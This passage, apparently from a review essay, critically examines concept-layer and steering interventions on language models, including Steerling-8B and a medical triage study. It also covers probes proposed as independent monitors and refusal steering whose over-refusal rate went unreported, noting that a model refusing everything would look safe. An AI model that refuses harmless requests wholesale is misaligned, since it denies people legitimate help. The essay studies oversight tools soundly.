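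Showing people errors more often would make the study cheaper, but it would also change what the study measures. People who see a model fail half of the time will stop trusting it, while an overseer in a hospital may see 50 correct predictions before a wrong one. The error rate should therefore stay close to the one expected in use, with more participants or longer sessions to collect enough errors. Longer sessions would also show whether people are still checking the concept list after the first hour.

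## Applying the same tests to language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also have a concept layer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues extended the CBM design to them in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released another example, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion adjustable parameters. Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that it trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

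### How the concept layer works

At each position in a text, a language model has an internal state, a long list of numbers from which it computes what to write. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, describe how Steerling turns this state into values for 33,732 supervised concepts. For concept i,

ĉᵢ = σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here h is the state, which has 4,096 numbers, wᵢ and bᵢ are weights learned in training, and σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. Each concept also has its own fixed vector eᵢ. The model multiplies each vector by the concept's value and adds them all up:

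known features = ĉ₁e₁ + ĉ₂e₂ + … + ĉ₃₃₇₃₂e₃₃₇₃₂

Setting concept i to a chosen value α shifts this sum by (α − ĉᵢ)eᵢ. Nguyen (2026) adds in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' account of how to control the model, that each output token's score is a linear function of the concept values and vectors. The immediate effect of an edit is therefore as easy to calculate as in the bird model with a linear f.

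It is less clear whether everything passes through the named concepts. Nguyen describes the layer as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. But the editing function that Basu and colleagues used covers only what the software calls "known" concepts, which suggests the model also has other features. They also concluded from their measurements that the known concepts contribute very little to the model's overall state. If they are right, Steerling is closer to a hybrid model with a large residual channel than to a strict CBM.

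### What changes when the output is text

The oracle in the image experiments relies on annotations, but nobody has annotated a patient's message for 33,732 concepts, let alone at every position in the text. It isn't obvious what the true value of "emergency" would be at the word "the". Researchers therefore choose a value by some other rule and observe the effect, which they call steering. Steering is an intervention, but it is a correction only if the new value is known to be true.

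The number of concepts is also a problem. At the 0.7 seconds per concept that Shin and colleagues estimated for birds, checking the whole list once would take over six and a half hours. In Basu and colleagues' data, though, 99.92% of the values were below 0.01, which leaves about 27 larger values per message. A person could read 27 concept names and might notice one that doesn't belong. But when a model misses a danger, the likely fault is that a concept that should be active isn't, and that concept would be among the other 33,700.

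Finally, generated text is harder to check than a predicted species, which a program can compare with a label. Researchers judge the text with keyword lists or a second language model, and both methods produce errors. Each word also depends on the words before it, so an edit that changes one early word may change everything after it, including content unrelated to the edited concept.

### The developer's steering results

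Steerling is a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually filling in masked positions. To add a concept, Nguyen injects its vector only at positions that are still masked, because this matches what the model received in training. To remove one, the program erases its contribution at the concept layer. In one demonstration, the unsteered model continues the words "Things to know before you start" into a guide to installing computer games, and injecting different concepts steers the continuation towards other subjects.

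Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A separate language model scored each text on how well it expressed the concept and how well it was written.

| | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |

The concepts clearly affect the output, but steering them lowers the quality score by 16%. The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either score is low. Nguyen takes the result to mean that both scores remain high, which seems generous. Combining the scores this way only makes sense if they share a scale, and on that scale the concept score of the steered text is less than half the quality score of the unsteered text.

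This test shows whether someone can steer a text towards a chosen topic, but a hospital would want to know whether entering a true fact corrects a wrong answer.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closer to a practical use. On a sample of prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, concept control reduced the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29%. A different eight-billion-parameter model, which the company had fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples, did worse.

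One of the two methods records the concept values that accompany the reply "I cannot help with that" and copies all of them onto a harmful prompt. This is close to overwriting the answer, and someone must already have decided that the prompt is harmful. Guide Labs doesn't report how often the model then refuses harmless requests, so the 29% figure is hard to interpret, since a model that refused everything would score 0%.

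### Overwriting concepts to recover missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tested whether steering could correct a language model's mistakes in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They used 400 short cases, 200 of them written by a physician, including 132 with a hazard such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case. The model wrote a free-text reply to each case, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

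For each case, the program picked 20 concepts whose average values differed most between hazards that Steerling had caught and hazards that it had missed. It left the case itself out of this calculation. It then set all 20 to the same value, trying five values from 0 to 1, or moved them to values typical of detected hazards. As a control, it did the same with random concepts. On the 132 hazards that the physician wrote, the results were:

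| Edit | Misses repaired | Detections broken | Hazards detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 |

The intervention repaired 20% of the misses, but the model detected eight fewer hazards overall. None of the five fixed values repaired more answers than it broke. Random concepts did no worse than hazard concepts, and the difference was not statistically significant.

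The second row is what Basu and colleagues call the best-performing hazard setting. It turns the hazard concepts *off*, which is not a correction. The program also chose concepts by the absolute size of the difference, so some of the 20 may have been more active when the model missed the danger. The setting in the third row is more sensible, but it still moves the concepts towards values that went with success on other patients, and those values may not be true of this one.

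The chosen concepts also had nearly the same average value in cases where the model detected the hazard (0.053) and cases where it missed it (0.051). Copying the average from successful cases therefore changes almost nothing, while a value of 1 is 1.6 times the largest that any concept reached in the data. Shi and colleagues blamed a similar mismatch when replacing every value in their image model did so much damage.

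### Why random edits changed so many answers

The median concept value was 0.000009, so setting 20 random concepts to 0 should leave the model practically untouched, yet this edit changed the outcome for 55 of the 132 hazards. Basu and colleagues attribute the changed answers to a general disturbance of the model's writing, but these results suggest a more basic cause.

After the random edit, Steerling detected 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected, so its earlier answer barely predicted its later one. If the two answers had been independent, with the same overall detection rates, we would expect about 60 outcomes to change.

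Randomness in the model's word choice could well explain this. For the baseline, Basu and colleagues used a setting that picks words partly at random, and they mention switching to the most likely word only for experiments on another model. They fixed the random seed, but that doesn't help much once a tiny numerical difference has changed one word. Researchers could settle the matter with little compute by running the unedited model twice, with different seeds, and counting how many detections appear and disappear.

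Steerling also barely distinguished hazards from harmless messages to begin with. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages. Nguyen notes that it is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, yet Basu and colleagues gave it instructions. They also describe applying the edits at every position and every step, whereas Nguyen injects concepts only at masked positions.

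So the experiment is good evidence that these particular edits give no useful control over Steerling's triage, but weak evidence about whether true corrections would help a language model that can do triage. Even so, Basu and colleagues sensibly conclude that regulators should ask for evidence that people can correct errors with such tools instead of assuming it from the architecture.

### Features found after training

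Most language models have no concept layer, so researchers look for something like concepts inside a finished model. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's state as a combination of many features, most of them zero at any one time:

features = max(0, hW + b)
rebuilt state = features × W′ + b′

Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the state accurately from few features. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognisable thing, and people name it afterwards. To intervene, a program sets a feature's value and passes the rebuilt state to the rest of the model.

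Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this field has the same aim as work on benign leakage. Researchers in the field want each feature to respond to a single concept, and the localisation condition can be read as a formal version of that aim. Espinosa Zarlenga cites experiments in which steering such features changed a model's behaviour in targeted ways, but doesn't test the comparison on language models.

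The results of Basu and colleagues seem to directly contradict this. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba that does follow instructions. The model detected 65 of the 144 hazards. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, then fixed the strongest 20 at their average value in detected cases, or at twice that. This didn't cause the model to detect any hazard it had missed or miss any it had detected. Fixing random features had no effect either.

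Their explanation is that later layers compensate for a change at one layer, but the autoencoder was also weak. It learned from 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature, all from the same 400 cases. Each token activated 1,455 features on average, which is not very sparse. And if more than a fifth of all features are associated with hazards, the information is spread out, whereas localisation requires it to be concentrated. Fixing 20 features leaves 3,675 others that may carry the same information.

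A result of exactly zero is also suspicious. An autoencoder rebuilds the state imperfectly, so passing on the rebuilt state should change at least a few replies, whichever features the program fixes. In the same model, adding a small random vector at a later layer changed 14 outcomes. Before concluding that later layers absorbed the edit, one would want to check that it reached the model by comparing next-word probabilities with and without it.

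### Steering vectors and the probe

A steering vector needs no named features. Basu and colleagues took Qwen's average state for detected hazards, subtracted its average state for missed ones, and scaled the result to length 1. While the model generated its reply, they added this vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the state at the last position of layer 23. These experiments always used the most likely next word, which reduces the role of chance.

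| Vector added | Strength | Misses repaired (of 79) | Detections broken (of 65) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Random vector | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random vector | 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| Steering vector | 10 | 19 | 4 | +15 |

At strength 5, the steering vector had a net gain of 10, while the random vector had a net loss of 6. A similar vector at layer 22 gained 11 at the same strength. These results are the study's best evidence that editing a model's internal state can repair its mistakes. At strength 10, Qwen detected 80 hazards instead of 65, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at that strength.

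The gain may be overstated because the program built and tested the vector on the same 144 hazards. The steering results also cover only hazards, so they don't show how many of the 256 harmless messages the steered model would have flagged. A vector that made Qwen send everyone to a doctor would appear to fix every miss and cause no new errors, even though it would wrongly flag all 256 harmless messages.

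The keyword program also missed replies that gave the right advice in other words, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raises the count of detections without steering from 65 to 105, so roughly half of the 79 "misses" may not have been misses. This undercounting could bias the comparison between steered and unsteered replies, although Basu and colleagues argue that it affects both equally. The steering vector comes from the difference between replies counted as detections and replies counted as misses. If those groups differ partly in wording, the vector may partly change wording, and some of the 19 repairs could be the same advice in phrases that the program recognises.

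The study used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's state and predicts whether the message contains a hazard. At layer 23, the probe's AUC was 0.982. Basu and colleagues compare this with the 45% of hazards that Qwen's replies flagged, and describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But an AUC and a detection rate are on different scales, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe was right on 96% of cases, and Qwen's replies, as first counted, were right on 70%.

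Even that gap may have little to do with medical knowledge. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patients' messages. A rule that used only writing style to flag every case the physician wrote would have an AUC of 0.83 and be right 80% of the time. The probe does better, so it must use something more. But it already had an AUC of 0.96 at the model's first layer, before most of the processing, which suggests that it relies heavily on vocabulary. Testing the probe separately on the physician's cases and the real messages would show how heavily.

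Basu and colleagues also suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that flags cases for a person to review. A clinician would read the patient's message, which clinicians already know how to do, and nobody would have to edit anything inside the model. But the monitor would need to work on real messages, where only 6% contained a hazard, so false alarms could easily outnumber true ones.

### Benchmarks that also score side effects

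In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured steering on 72 targets concerning personality, sentiment and style. The targets have three levels of detail: expressing a general quality, such as autonomy; expressing it in a particular way, such as presenting decisions as the model's own; and using a specific expression, such as "self-authored". A language model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on the intended quality, on following the user's instruction, and on fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores falls sharply if steering ruins any of them.

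The models included the same Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Averaged over the three subjects, its harmonic means were:

| Method | General quality | Manner of expression | Specific expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| Difference-of-averages vector | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
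| Vector trained for the target | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |

For the first two levels of detail, a steering vector made by subtracting averages, much like the one in the triage study, raises the score about as high as a plain instruction does, and the replies stay readable and on topic. The same method fails almost completely when the target is a specific expression. That matters for triage, where "stop taking these two drugs together" is more specific than a general quality such as "this patient may be in danger."

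The comparison with prompting is more awkward for an overseer, since anyone who wants a different reply can simply ask for it. The plain instruction scored about the same as the trained vector for a general quality and higher at the two finer levels. The instruction with three examples scored highest at all three levels. However, the benchmark measures side effects only as lapses in fluency and in following instructions, so it could miss a triage reply that is fluent and follows instructions but is medically wrong.

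Side effects also depend on how long the steering lasts. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, applied existing steering methods only briefly, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering that token alone often kept much of the intended effect and preserved more of the model's general ability than steering throughout. The trade-off between effect and general ability was competitive with that of prompting, and sometimes better.

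They also give a reason why a brief edit might act like a prompt. In a language model, an attention head combines information from earlier tokens as a weighted average:

output = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here vⱼ is token j's contribution and aⱼ is its weight. Adding a prompt token p adds one term to the numerator and one to the denominator. Editing an existing token t has the same effect if its new weight is aₜ + aₚ and its new contribution is the weighted average of vₜ and vₚ. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable edit exists under certain conditions. The proof covers one layer with the other tokens' states held fixed, so it doesn't establish that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

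### What carries over from image models

Some of the problems in image CBMs also apply to language models, for the same reasons. An edit can fail if a second copy of the information remains elsewhere, such as in an unnamed unit that responds to dark wings in an image CBM, or in thousands of other hazard features in a language model. In both, setting values far outside the range seen in training can produce bad outputs. Edits that correct wrong answers may also break right ones, so tests have to measure the net gain.

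The evidence for *correction* applies to language models only by analogy, because none of the experiments on them entered annotated true concept values. The high accuracy of fully corrected bird models therefore doesn't show that people could repair a language model by editing its concepts, and the failure on triage doesn't show that true corrections would be useless. The leakage scores and the ceiling for incomplete lists also have no direct counterpart here, because both require true concept values.

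A narrower task would allow a proper test. Researchers could take messages in which a few facts decide the right advice, such as whether the patient is pregnant or takes a certain drug, and have clinicians annotate those facts. They would need a model that performs well on the task and has a named concept for each fact. A program would then use the annotations to correct only the concept values the model got wrong, and reviewers would judge the replies to both dangerous and harmless messages. Repeated runs without edits would show how much the replies vary by chance.

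The most important test would compare using the concept controls with typing the missing fact into the prompt. If adding "the patient is pregnant" to the prompt corrects as many replies and introduces no more errors, an overseer has little reason to use the concept controls.
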